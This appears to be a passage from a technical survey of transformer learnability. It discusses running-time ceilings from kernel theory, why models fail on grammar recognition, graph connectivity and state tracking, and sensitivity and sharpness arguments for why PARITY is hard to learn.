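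The assumption's most important feature is that T doesn't appear in it. If the difference also grew in proportion to √T, N would have to grow like √T, so N² would grow like T and the limit would be T³ again.

Davidovich and Ringel prove the assumption with γ = 5 in one lazy case, where a transformer trains on all its examples at once, with weight decay and added noise, and predicts a single token. The proof applies to the prediction averaged over the training noise, not to the prediction of any one trained network. For the NTK, they rely on an analogy with earlier convergence results for feed-forward and convolutional networks, which assume a fixed input size. They acknowledge that how well this rate holds on inputs so unlike the training data "has not been fully explored yet".

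Even where the assumption is proved, T^(2+ε) hides a large factor. With γ = 5, that factor is (log T)¹⁰, which is more than four billion at T = 10,000. If constants are ignored, (log T)¹⁰·T² falls below (log T)²·T³ only when T exceeds about 200 billion, so the T^(2+ε) bound is the better one only for inputs far longer than any that researchers have tested.

The assumption remains unproved in the rich regime. The proof for the lazy case relies on the infinite network's outputs being Gaussian, and under rich scaling they are not. Davidovich and Ringel cite theoretical work suggesting that γ could be close to zero in the rich regime, which would make the hidden factor harmless. This regime matters most for practical networks, whose features change during training. The T³ theorem does not cover it, so for networks that learn features, the argument for any limit on running time depends on the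 assumption.

The architecture is simplified too. It has no residual connections, which in most transformers add each layer's input to its output, and no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. Neither omission seems likely to change the exponent much.

### A ceiling for every width

An ordinary transformer of fixed size runs in about T² steps, so no training can make it capture a task that requires more. Davidovich and Ringel add that unlimited width doesn't help, even though a sufficiently wide network can represent effectively any function, including ones that take exponential time to compute.

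This limit arises because a network trained on few examples amounts to a sum of few similarities, each of which takes little computation. Some setting of the infinite network would solve a harder task, but training on so few examples cannot reach it. The same kind of limit applies to any learner that combines few examples with a similarity measure that is quick to compute. Davidovich and Ringel find that computing one similarity takes only on the order of T steps for an infinitely wide feed-forward network without attention, so the same reasoning would put that network's limit near T.

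The theorem doesn't distinguish between tasks below the ceiling, so it is a stretch to call this a bias against complex algorithms. It doesn't predict that a network will learn a T log T procedure more easily than a T^1.9 one, or that it will learn either of them. Davidovich and Ringel recognise that their estimate may be too generous. They conjecture that the kernel gives most of its weight to simple sparse functions, which depend on only a few tokens. They don't offer a proof, which would help show which tasks below the ceiling are easy to learn.

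The assumption behind the T² bound would also restrict computational depth. It implies that a fixed-depth network whose width grows only like a power of log T can imitate an infinitely wide one. If this network still works when its numbers are rounded to about log T bits, it can compute only problems in TC0, the class that also limits what ordinary transformers can compute in a single pass. An infinitely wide transformer could then fail to capture a task that takes only linear time, because the task needs too many successive stages.

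Neither bound covers chain of thought, because the total number of steps then depends on how many tokens the model writes. The definition of capture still makes sense for such models, but Davidovich and Ringel leave the corresponding limit to future work.

### Shortest path and minimum cut are cheap

Of the six tasks that Davidovich and Ringel tried, five have algorithms well below the T² ceiling.

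| Task | Steps for a good algorithm on these instances | Needs more than T²? | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | About T | No | Yes |
| Sorting a fixed set of values | About T | No | Yes |
| String matching | About T | No | On average |
| Shortest path | About T log T | No | No |
| Minimum cut | About T(log T)² | No | No |
| Grammar recognition | At most about T^2.25 | Unknown | No |

The three captured tasks require little more than one pass over the input. Induction requires searching for the earlier trigger, string matching requires a comparison at each position, and sorting requires counting how often each value occurs.

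Breadth-first search finds a shortest path by visiting the source's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the target. It processes each node and edge a bounded number of times. At the higher of the two densities Davidovich and Ringel mention, a graph of T nodes has on the order of T log T edges, so the search takes about T log T steps. At the lower density, the number of edges is proportional to T, so the search is faster.

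Minimum cut looks harder in their account because they use an older bound for general graphs, the number of nodes times the number of edges. This comes to about T² log T, which puts the task right at the ceiling. Much faster algorithms exist. The size of the smallest cut equals the largest flow that the edges can carry from source to target, and Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, compute that flow exactly in m^(1+o(1)) steps for a graph with m edges, where the o(1) shrinks to zero as the graph grows. With about T log T edges, the number of steps grows only slightly faster than T, even on the worst graphs.

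These graphs don't need the new algorithm. Each edge can carry one unit, so the flow cannot exceed the number of edges at the source, which is typically about log T. The classical Ford-Fulkerson method starts with no flow and repeatedly searches for a route that can carry one more unit. It needs about log T searches of about T log T steps each, which gives the T(log T)² in the table.

Two of the three failures happened on tasks that take almost as few steps as the tasks the networks learned, so running time cannot explain them. Davidovich and Ringel point out that these failures don't contradict their theory, because an upper bound on running time doesn't imply that networks will learn everything below it.

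### Grammar recognition and matrix multiplication

Davidovich and Ringel present the third failure, in recognising strings from a context-free grammar, as predicted by their T² bound. The bound predicts it only if typical strings from their grammar take more than about T² steps to recognise, which nobody has shown.

The textbook method fills in a table that records which variables can generate each stretch of the string. A variable A can generate the stretch from i to j if the grammar has a rule that turns A into B and C, and B can generate the part from i to k and C the part from k to j for some point k. There are on the order of T² stretches with up to T dividing points each, so the method takes about T³ steps. This is within the T^(3+ε) bound, so only the conditional T² bound could exclude the task.

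Checking whether a suitable k exists, for all i and j at once, is the same as multiplying two matrices of zeros and ones and looking for entries above zero. In 1975 Leslie Valiant used this to speed up grammar recognition, arranging the computation so that nearly all of it consists of such products. Recognition therefore takes about as long as multiplying two T-by-T matrices, or T^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication.

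For decades the best estimates of ω fell slowly, reaching about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. If so, recognising strings would take little more than T² steps, and neither of Davidovich and Ringel's bounds would exclude it. But in November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The upper bound, ω ≤ 9/4, had appeared in October without an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied one that multiplies matrices of whole numbers in about n^(9/4) operations. With this algorithm, Valiant's method takes about T^(9/4) steps. For a string of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, that is 5.6 million steps, compared with one million for T² and a billion for T³.

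The same advance probably lowers Davidovich and Ringel's first bound. The T³ in their kernel calculation comes from multiplying, factorising and diagonalising T-by-T matrices, and in theory all of these can run at close to the speed of fast matrix multiplication. The bound would then drop to about T^(9/4), and the running time of grammar recognition would still match it.

The new lower bound on ω applies to arithmetic circuits that compute every entry of a matrix product exactly, so it doesn't prove that grammar recognition takes more than T² steps. A parser only needs to determine which entries are above zero, and it could avoid matrix products altogether. Maier makes the same point about other algorithms whose running times depend on ω, noting that better ones may exist "by other routes".

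The most relevant evidence comes from *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* (2015), which links grammar recognition to the k-clique problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to one another. Any substantial improvement on Valiant's method would give a faster algorithm for finding cliques than any now known. A similar earlier result needed a grammar whose size grew at least as fast as the sixth power of the string's length, but this one holds even for grammars of constant size, such as the one Davidovich and Ringel used.

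Arguments of this type lost some of their support in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that checking whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the number of variables, and it was part of the reason to believe that finding cliques is hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true, but they no longer have that support. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, describes how two more hardness assumptions were refuted in the same month. One was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and the other was that finding all the shortest distances in a graph with n vertices and weighted edges takes about n³. Both problems can now be solved slightly faster, with exponents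 of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

A loss that small would not matter here, because the T² ceiling excludes grammar recognition as long as the true exponent is above 2, and Valiant's method leaves a margin of a quarter. The larger problem is that the clique argument concerns only the worst strings of the worst grammars. It shows that some grammar is probably hard, but others are easy. For example, a single pass with a counter can recognise balanced brackets. The argument also translates graphs into specially built strings, so it gives no reason to think that random strings are equally hard. The EPTHS criterion requires random strings to be that hard, for the particular grammar and mixture of valid and altered strings in the experiment.

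Even if typical strings do take more than T² steps, the network's failure would not be evidence for the new theorem. The network had a fixed size, so counting its operations would be enough to explain the failure. The theorem would further imply only that a wider network would have failed too.

A shortage of operations is also an unlikely cause on short strings. By the count L·H·d·T², the network, with 12 layers, four heads and vectors of length 128, performs about 600,000 operations on a string of 10 tokens. The textbook method examines only 165 combinations of stretch and dividing point on that string, so the network has over 3,000 operations for each. It has more than 300 per combination at 100 tokens and about 37 at 1,000. The number it needs depends on how many rules the grammar has, but running time becomes a plausible obstacle only as the strings get long.

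The number of layers could be an obstacle much sooner. Davidovich and Ringel set the grammar's rule probabilities so that the average tree depth grows like √T. A 12-layer network that moved up the tree one level per layer would run out of layers on trees more than 12 levels deep, however few operations each level took.

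## Graph search and state tracking: cheap to compute, hard to learn

Graph connectivity and state tracking are two families of tasks that show a network may fail to learn a procedure even when the procedure takes very few steps. Graph connectivity requires deciding which nodes of a graph are joined by a path. State tracking requires following something that changes as the tokens go by, such as the order of five objects that keep swapping places. An ordinary computer solves either problem in time roughly proportional to the size of the input. What a transformer learns depends on how many layers it has and which examples it trains on.

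### Connectivity and the number of layers

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of being neighbours. Each token stood for one node, and its vector listed the node itself and its neighbours. For every pair of nodes, the network had to output whether a path joined them. It got nearly every new random graph of the same kind completely right. But it got almost no graphs right when they consisted of two separate chains of 10 nodes, or two separate cliques of 10 nodes, in which every node neighbours every other node in its clique. Changing the training settings or adding layers did not help.

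Yet two layers are enough for these chains. Ye and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward networks, sets negative attention scores to zero instead of using softmax, and appends each layer's output to the token vectors instead of adding it. With L layers, some setting of the weights gives the correct answer for every graph whose diameter, the most steps needed to get between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L.

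These weights compute powers of a matrix. Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are neighbours or the same node, and a 0 otherwise. Entry (i, j) of A^k counts the k-step walks from i to j, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when j is at most k steps from i. If each token holds its node's row of A^m, comparing queries with keys multiplies two copies of A^m, and averaging the values multiplies in a third. The result is A^(3m), so each layer triples the distance the network can cover.

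Take a chain of 10 nodes, numbered in order. At first, node 1's list contains nodes 1 and 2, and node 3's list contains nodes 2, 3 and 4. Both lists contain node 2, so node 1 gives node 3 a positive attention score and copies its list. Node 1's list now extends to node 4, three steps away. In the second layer, node 7's list runs from node 4 to node 10. It shares node 4 with node 1's list, so node 1 copies it and reaches node 10, nine steps away. An eleventh node would need a third layer, because two layers reach only 3² = 9 steps. The required depth grows slowly with diameter, so a diameter of 100 takes five layers, since 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243.

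The limit is exact if the weights cannot be negative. Ye and colleagues prove that every L-layer network with such weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided the graph has enough nodes (23 for two layers). Trained networks had the same limit even though their weights could be negative. Simplified networks with two and three layers were reliable only for nodes up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and a standard two-layer transformer was also limited to 9 steps.

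### Training graphs that favour a shortcut

The two-layer network could have learned matrix powers, but its training graphs favoured a different rule. Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected, and Ye and colleagues observed that trained networks come to treat all node names alike. They prove that the weights of such a network split into two parts. One part computes matrix powers by checking whether the same nodes appear on two lists. The other uses only the number of nodes on each list, so it predicts a connection between any two nodes that both have many neighbours.

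This guess is often right in random graphs, where nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on a graph made of two separate cliques of 10 nodes, where every node has nine neighbours but more than half of all pairs have no path between them.

Early in training, both parts grow, because either one can correct the network's errors on nearby pairs. In a one-layer network, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, disconnected graphs weaken the counting part, which wrongly predicts connections between separate clusters. Connected nodes more than 3^L steps apart strengthen it, because matrix powers cannot reach that far and counting neighbours is the only way left to reduce the error. If training includes many such pairs, the network ends up relying on the count. (The proof covers only the simplified transformer, with nonnegative weights that treat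 all nodes alike.)

This suggests leaving out training graphs whose diameter is too large for the network. When Ye and colleagues trained the standard two-layer transformer again using only random graphs of diameter 9 or less, it succeeded on the two chains and improved on the two cliques. The best training set included diameters up to the network's limit but none above it. In the simplified transformer, a small share of oversized graphs did no harm, but training only on easy graphs did. One-layer networks can cover three steps, yet those trained only on diameters of at most 2 failed on chains that required all three.

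A bias towards low running time does not by itself explain why the network learned to count neighbours instead of multiplying matrices. Counting takes fewer steps, but changing the training graphs changed which procedure the network learned without changing how many steps either one takes.

### Search in larger graphs

Earlier experiments found that good training data is not always enough. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps needed to find the goal when searching from the start. Most random graphs need a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A six-layer network trained on 883 million random examples of up to 41 nodes each did poorly at a lookahead of 5.

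Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and the answer couldn't be guessed from simple cues. The network became nearly perfect when trained on the same number of these examples. Another network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. The networks used an algorithm related to the matrix-power algorithm. Each node's token stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and in each layer the token adds the set stored by a node at the edge of its own set. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because their training didn't require more. Saparov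 and colleagues think this is why the second network stopped at 14.

Larger graphs were harder to learn even with the improved data. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, on 236 million examples each. As the maximum size increased, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. A lack of layers is unlikely to be the reason, because eight layers that each double the distance searched could cover 256 steps, more than any path in a 41-node graph. Wider networks did no better, and on graphs of up to 31 nodes, a network's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to find the solution.

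Writing out the search didn't remove the difficulty either. Depth-first search follows a route to a dead end, then backs up to the last node with an unexplored branch. Three layers were enough to predict the next step at every graph size Saparov and colleagues tried, but training became harder as the graphs grew. All these networks were small, and the paper leaves open whether much larger ones would do better.

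*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) has since proved that gradient training can teach a two-layer transformer to perform depth-first search on graphs it has not seen. The proof requires a carefully chosen set of written-out searches that treats all nodes alike, and it tracks only the attention weights that matter for the task. Each token vector has a separate place for every possible node, so a network built for 40 nodes cannot accept a graph with 80. The theorem therefore shows that suitable data can make depth-first search learnable at a given graph size, but training could still become harder as the size increases.

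### Automata and their shortcuts

State tracking is easiest to study with a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. The automaton for PARITY has two states. Another automaton tracks the position of a walker who moves left or right along a row of squares but cannot go past either end. Tracking the order of five objects takes 120 states, one for each possible order. A computer can run any of these automata by reading one symbol at a time and looking up the next state in a table.

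*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that a transformer cannot follow this step-by-step procedure for long because it runs out of layers. Each symbol requires a new state that depends on the previous one, and information inside a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the network computes the current state in layer 5, it can compute the next one in layer 6 at the earliest.

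However, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that every finite automaton has a much shallower solution than computing the states one by one. Each symbol acts as a function that sends every state to a next state, and two successive functions combine into one. One round can combine symbols 1 and 2, symbols 3 and 4, and so on, in parallel. The next round combines these pairs into groups of four. A sequence of 100 symbols takes seven rounds, because 2⁷ is 128. The number of layers therefore grows like log T. The vectors can stay short because each function is a list with one entry per state.

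For many automata, the depth doesn't need to grow with T. Krohn and Rhodes showed in 1965 that an automaton can be broken down into simple parts connected in a chain. In automata called solvable, each part is either a counter that returns to zero after reaching a fixed number or a memory cell that a symbol can reset. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. For a counter, attention adds up the earlier symbols and the feed-forward network finds the remainder. The number of parts depends on the number of states but not on T, so the depth is constant, although the layers may have to be extremely wide.

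The automaton that tracks five objects is not solvable, meaning its rearrangements cannot be broken down into counters. The task therefore probably lies outside TC0 and needs depth that grows with input length.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds such shortcuts. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. The best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences for every automaton, including the one for five objects. With at most 16 layers, these networks could not have computed 100 states one after another, so they must have used some shortcut. Training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best.

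The shortcuts worked less well on unusual inputs. Only about one in 60,000 random 100-bit strings contains more than 70 ones, so a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is even has had little chance to learn the answer for a count of 75. In the PARITY experiments, accuracy fell on strings with unusually many or few ones, and it fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the network had seen all of them, helped only partly. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate in all of these tests.

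### How much data state tracking takes

These failures might matter little if a network's training data could cover every length it will be used on. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data that would take. Their main task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. This requires m states, and with m = 2 it is PARITY. For each m and each maximum length, they looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They trained networks more than 200,000 times in total.

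The table gives the number of training sequences for a six-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM. The sequences varied in length, and both networks received the correct running total at every token.

| Modulus m | Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 313 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 11,700 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 671 | 153 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 million | 80 |
| 20 | 5 | 4,500 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 190,900 | 934 |
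| 20 | 20 | Not learned | 870 |

The transformer needs more data as either the number of states or the length increases, and far more when both do. The LSTM also needs more data for more states, but longer sequences reduce the number it needs, because each one provides more running totals to learn from. (Two sequences were enough for PARITY partly because only one of the 15 runs had to succeed.)

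This way of training favours the LSTM. Transformers do better when they read the whole sequence first and then write out the running totals as a chain of thought. With m = 5 and lengths up to 20, the transformer then needs 1,700 sequences instead of 2 million. That is still about 20 times what the LSTM needs when it gets a running total at every token.

The transformer did worst when it received only the final answer. In that setting, it learned PARITY for lengths up to 10, but not up to 20. Only about two million bit strings have between 2 and 20 bits, and the transformer failed even with nearly all of them in its training set, while the LSTM needed only 64 training strings. Intermediate answers may also explain how Liu and colleagues' transformers could learn PARITY on 100 bits when others fail on much shorter strings. Their networks received an answer after every bit, including the first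 few, where the task is easy.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether a network uses the same mechanism at different lengths. They trained a separate network on each length, added up the examples these networks needed, and divided the total by the number a single network needed to learn all the lengths. If nine separate networks need 100 examples each and one network can learn all nine lengths from 300, this sharing factor is 900/300 = 3, which suggests that what the single network learns at one length helps at the others. A factor of 1 suggests that it learns each length separately.

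For addition modulo 5 with lengths from 2 to 10, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was only 0.28, so a single network needed more than three times as many examples as all the separate networks combined. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1, except with chain of thought, which requires them to store the whole input before producing any output. The results were similar for rearrangements of five objects. Networks with high factors also tended to succeed on sequences twice as long as those in training, while the transformers rarely did better than chance on them.

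Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each architecture can access at each step. A recurrent network has only its current state, so it has to update that state as each token arrives, using the same weights every time. They call this an induction bias, after proofs by induction, in which one argument covers every step. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens, so it can learn one way to combine 10 numbers and a different way to combine 11.

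### Too few layers, or a bias against serial steps?

Some of these failures come from limits on expressivity. A two-layer network of the kind Ye and colleagues analysed cannot connect nodes 10 steps apart in every graph, however it is trained. A fixed-depth network probably also cannot track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that depth proportional to log T is necessary and sufficient for automata in general, but they note that the proof shows only that solutions can be constructed, not that training finds them.

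Lack of depth cannot explain the failures on modular addition, since one sufficiently wide layer can compute it for any fixed input length. It also doesn't explain why training rarely succeeded on larger graphs, when eight layers should have been enough.

It is harder to show that training is biased against serial computation. Liu and colleagues' networks had too few layers for 100 serial steps, so their use of shortcuts isn't evidence of what they would have learned with more layers. A fairer comparison needs sequences short enough for the network to handle one step at a time. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary seven-layer transformer and a recurrent transformer on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps of five objects. The recurrent transformer applies a single layer repeatedly, once for each swap. Both networks reached 100% accuracy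 on new sequences of the training lengths. On 11 to 19 swaps, the recurrent network was 90.6% accurate and the ordinary one 28.1%.

Adding layers to the ordinary transformer helped little. A wider version with 12 layers, enough for one swap per layer during training, scored 38.1% on sequences of 11 to 19 swaps and zero on 20 to 40. It also had enough depth for a general parallel solution, since combining 40 swaps in pairs takes only six rounds. A larger recurrent network scored 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps. The ordinary transformer may therefore fail more because each layer has its own weights than because it avoids serial steps. Nothing in its design makes it reuse in one layer what it has learned in another.

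Recurrent networks could still fail. When Jung and colleagues added ordinary positional encodings to the small recurrent network, its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%, and to 0.3% when they also described each swap with several tokens instead of one. Even the best networks were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

Some tasks seem to need serial updates. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer that passes a state from each token to the next. It tracked swaps of five objects with 97% accuracy at eight times the training length, compared with under 1% for a standard transformer. When it passed the state on only once every four tokens, its accuracy on swap sequences of length 64 fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on 64-bit PARITY stayed at 99%. Automata theory would suggest this difference, since PARITY has a constant-depth solution and tracking five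 objects probably doesn't.

Graph search fits this explanation less well because it has no fixed order of steps. *PAR* (2026) points out that a search can explore all the nodes at the edge of the searched region at once. The paper trains recurrent transformers so that each repetition matches one step of the task. This method worked at eight times the training depth on a chain of table lookups, where each lookup depends on the one before. On graph reachability, neither this method nor the alternatives reached 3.5 times the training depth.

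Modular addition remains the hardest case for both explanations. It doesn't need many layers, and a bias against serial steps shouldn't stop the network from learning the parallel solution. But as with PARITY, changing any one of the input numbers always changes the answer.

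## Why functions that depend on every input bit are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin argue that transformers struggle to learn functions like PARITY because the output depends on every input bit. On long inputs, a transformer can compute such a function only if its weights are extremely precise.

### The average sensitivity of four functions

Average sensitivity is the average number of single-bit flips that change a function's yes-or-no answer. Hahn and Rofin extend it to functions with other outputs. They write bits and answers as 1 and −1, flip each bit in turn, add up the squared changes in the output and divide by four. Reversing a yes-or-no answer changes the output by 2, which adds 2²/4 = 1 to the result, so for yes-or-no functions the result is still the number of flips that change the answer.

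| Function | Output | Flips that matter on 100 bits | Average sensitivity at 100 bits | Average sensitivity at T bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of ones is even | All, on every string | 100 | T |
| MAJORITY | Whether more than half the bits are ones | About half, but only on strings with 50 or 51 ones | About 8 | About 0.8·√T |
| FIRST | The first bit | Only the first | 1 | 1 |
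| MEAN | The average of the bits | All, but each moves the output by only 0.02 | 0.01 | 1/T |

On 100-bit inputs, MAJORITY's average sensitivity comes entirely from strings with 50 or 51 ones. About 8% of strings have exactly 50 ones, and flipping any of their 50 zeros creates a majority. Another 8% have 51 ones, and flipping any of those ones destroys the majority. Each group adds about 4 to the average. In the remaining 84% of strings, flipping a single bit never changes the output.

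(Average sensitivity is also useful for studying expressivity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues, in their analysis of PARITY, use a theorem that limits the average sensitivity of any function given by the sign of a low-degree polynomial.)

### From averaging to fragile weights

Hahn and Rofin's argument starts with how softmax attention spreads over long inputs. If the attention scores stay within a fixed range, each token in an input of T tokens gets a share of at most order 1/T, so flipping one bit changes what any other token receives by an amount of that order. Without layer normalisation, later layers can multiply this change only by a constant. The network reads its answer from the last token, and for PARITY that answer has to switch between 1 and −1 when any bit flips.

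Transformers learn FIRST easily, even though one bit also decides its answer, because a head can give the first token a much higher score than the others. The reasoning above would, on its own, predict that FIRST is hard, so Hahn and Rofin prove a finer bound that allows for sharply focused heads. If each of the T bits is flipped separately, the resulting changes in one token's first-layer attention weights add up to at most order log T for nearly every string, however large the query and key weights are. Because the attention weights sum to one, a head can depend heavily on a few tokens but not on all of them.

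The bound has rare exceptions. For example, if an attention head gives a high score to every 1, then flipping any bit in a string of zeros moves nearly all the attention to that bit, so the head is sensitive to every position. But a random string already contains many ones, so one more makes little difference.

Layer normalisation offers a way around this limit. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a flip changes a vector from (0.001, −0.001) to (−0.001, 0.001). The standard deviation is 0.001 in both cases, so layer normalisation turns the two vectors into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The difference between them is now a thousand times larger. (Real implementations add a small constant, ε, to the variance before taking its square root, which limits the amplification.)

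Hahn and Rofin prove that highly sensitive functions need either large weights or a lot of this amplification. If A is the function's average sensitivity and H the number of heads, then

C × (average squared amplification) ≥ A/√(T·log T) − H/T

where C is a constant that depends on the size of the weights, and grows exponentially with the attention weights above the first layer. For PARITY, the right-hand side is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits, and it keeps growing. For the other three functions it doesn't grow. MAJORITY needs increasing amplification only on the rare strings where the vote is nearly tied.

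A network that relies on large amplification breaks easily when its weights change. In the example above, if a small weight change adds (0.01, −0.01) to both vectors, they become (0.011, −0.011) and (0.009, −0.009). Layer normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the flip no longer has any effect. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and high amplification requires all of them to be almost equal. A random change to the weights will almost certainly make them less equal, which lowers the amplification and therefore the network's sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin also prove that a function with much lower average sensitivity than PARITY must give substantially different outputs, so the altered network no longer computes PARITY.

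### The sharpness theorem

A network's error is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights, and gradient training moves downhill. Around a flat minimum, nearby settings have almost the same error, while around a sharp one the error rises steeply. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by moving the weights a small distance ρ in a random direction and recording the squared change in the output, averaged over random inputs and directions.

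Their theorem applies when the length d of the token vectors is more than 12 times the number of layers L, as it is in typical models. For a network that computes a yes-or-no function, if T first grows without limit and ρ then shrinks to zero, the sharpness is at least the limit of

A/T − L·e^(−c·d)

for some positive constant c. The second term is tiny when the vectors are long, so the bound depends almost entirely on the fraction of flips that change the answer.

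For PARITY, that fraction is always 1. The squared change would be 1 if the altered network output 0, halfway between yes and no, for every string. For MAJORITY, the fraction is 0.08 at 100 bits and 0.008 at 10,000 bits, and it approaches zero as the input gets longer, so the theorem doesn't require MAJORITY's minimum to be sharp. The same is true of FIRST and MEAN.

At any fixed input length, a small enough change to the weights of a PARITY network does no harm, but any change, however small, typically ruins the network on inputs beyond some length. So even if training comes very close to weights that compute PARITY at every length, the network will fail on long enough strings. Chiang and Cholak had noticed that a small change to one weight in their hand-built PARITY network greatly increased its error, and the theorem implies that no other design can avoid this weakness.

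The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it. A narrow minimum occupies little space, and ordinary training steps could jump over it, but Hahn and Rofin do not prove that this happens. Their results also concern the limit of very long inputs. In the amplification bound, C is at least several hundred even for the small networks they trained, so the inequality places no constraint on strings shorter than millions of bits. Experiments are needed to show whether sharpness matters at practical lengths.

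### Measured sharpness

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on all four functions, using ten separate networks for each function and string length from 4 to 30 bits. They then added random noise to the weights of the networks that had learned their function and measured how much the output changed.

PARITY's sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each additional bit and was close to the theoretical limit of 1 at about 30 bits. MAJORITY's rose by only 0.0018 per bit, and FIRST's and MEAN's hardly changed. In smaller networks trained on longer strings, sharpness again increased for MAJORITY but changed little for FIRST or MEAN. Hahn and Rofin left PARITY out of that comparison because it was not feasible to train networks on it at those lengths.

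The training runs also fit the argument. On 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. Weight decay then gradually reduced the weights, and amplification rose to compensate. These observations confirm that the solutions are sharp, but a sharp solution could still be easy to find, so the theory also needs evidence that training favours flatter minima when both sharp and flat ones are available.

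Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Each transformer's answers on the remaining strings show which function it learned. On average, this function was less sensitive than the true one. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings for each of the two functions, and found flatter minima for the less sensitive one. So when the training data was consistent with both functions, training tended to produce the one with the flatter minimum. The experiment doesn't show whether flatness caused this or merely accompanied low sensitivity.

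### Is FIRST unlearnable?

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. They looked at how many strings have sensitivity 0, where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged, rather than at average sensitivity. MAJORITY has exponentially many such strings, while PARITY and FIRST have none.

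They prove that once the inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least T^((d−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0, where d is again the length of the token vectors and L is the number of layers. With d = 128 and L = 2, this is T^26.75. A yes-or-no function chosen at random has only one such string on average, so the result reflects a bias in the architecture. The proof builds on Hahn and Rofin's. Random weights rarely make a vector's entries nearly equal, so amplification is usually too weak for flipping a single bit to change the answer.

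A transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute PARITY or FIRST on long enough strings, and Kövér and colleagues call both functions "provably unlearnable for long enough inputs". Yet when they trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, every network trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned its function perfectly, while the networks trained on PARITY did not reach the right sensitivities.

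One reason is that 100 bits is too short for the theorem to apply. There are only 2^T strings of T bits, and T^26.75 exceeds 2^T until T reaches about 206. A network with d = 128 and L = 2 therefore cannot have the guaranteed number of sensitivity-0 strings at 100 bits. The theorem also gives no upper limit on how long the strings must be before failures appear.

The theorem also assumes that the weights stay fixed as the input grows without limit, and that the output's confidence must stay above a fixed margin. Transformers then fail on FIRST because softmax attention cannot stay focused on the first token. Chiang and Cholak proved that if the attention scores are multiplied by log T, where T is the input length, a transformer can recognise FIRST at every length with any desired confidence. Hahn and Rofin show that scaling the first layer's scores this way doesn't make PARITY any less fragile.

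Another result from Kövér and colleagues suggests that failure in this limit is a poor predictor of what is hard to learn. If layer normalisation includes the usual constant ε, a transformer with fixed weights gives the same answer to every string of a given length once the strings are long enough. It then fails on every function that isn't constant, including MAJORITY.

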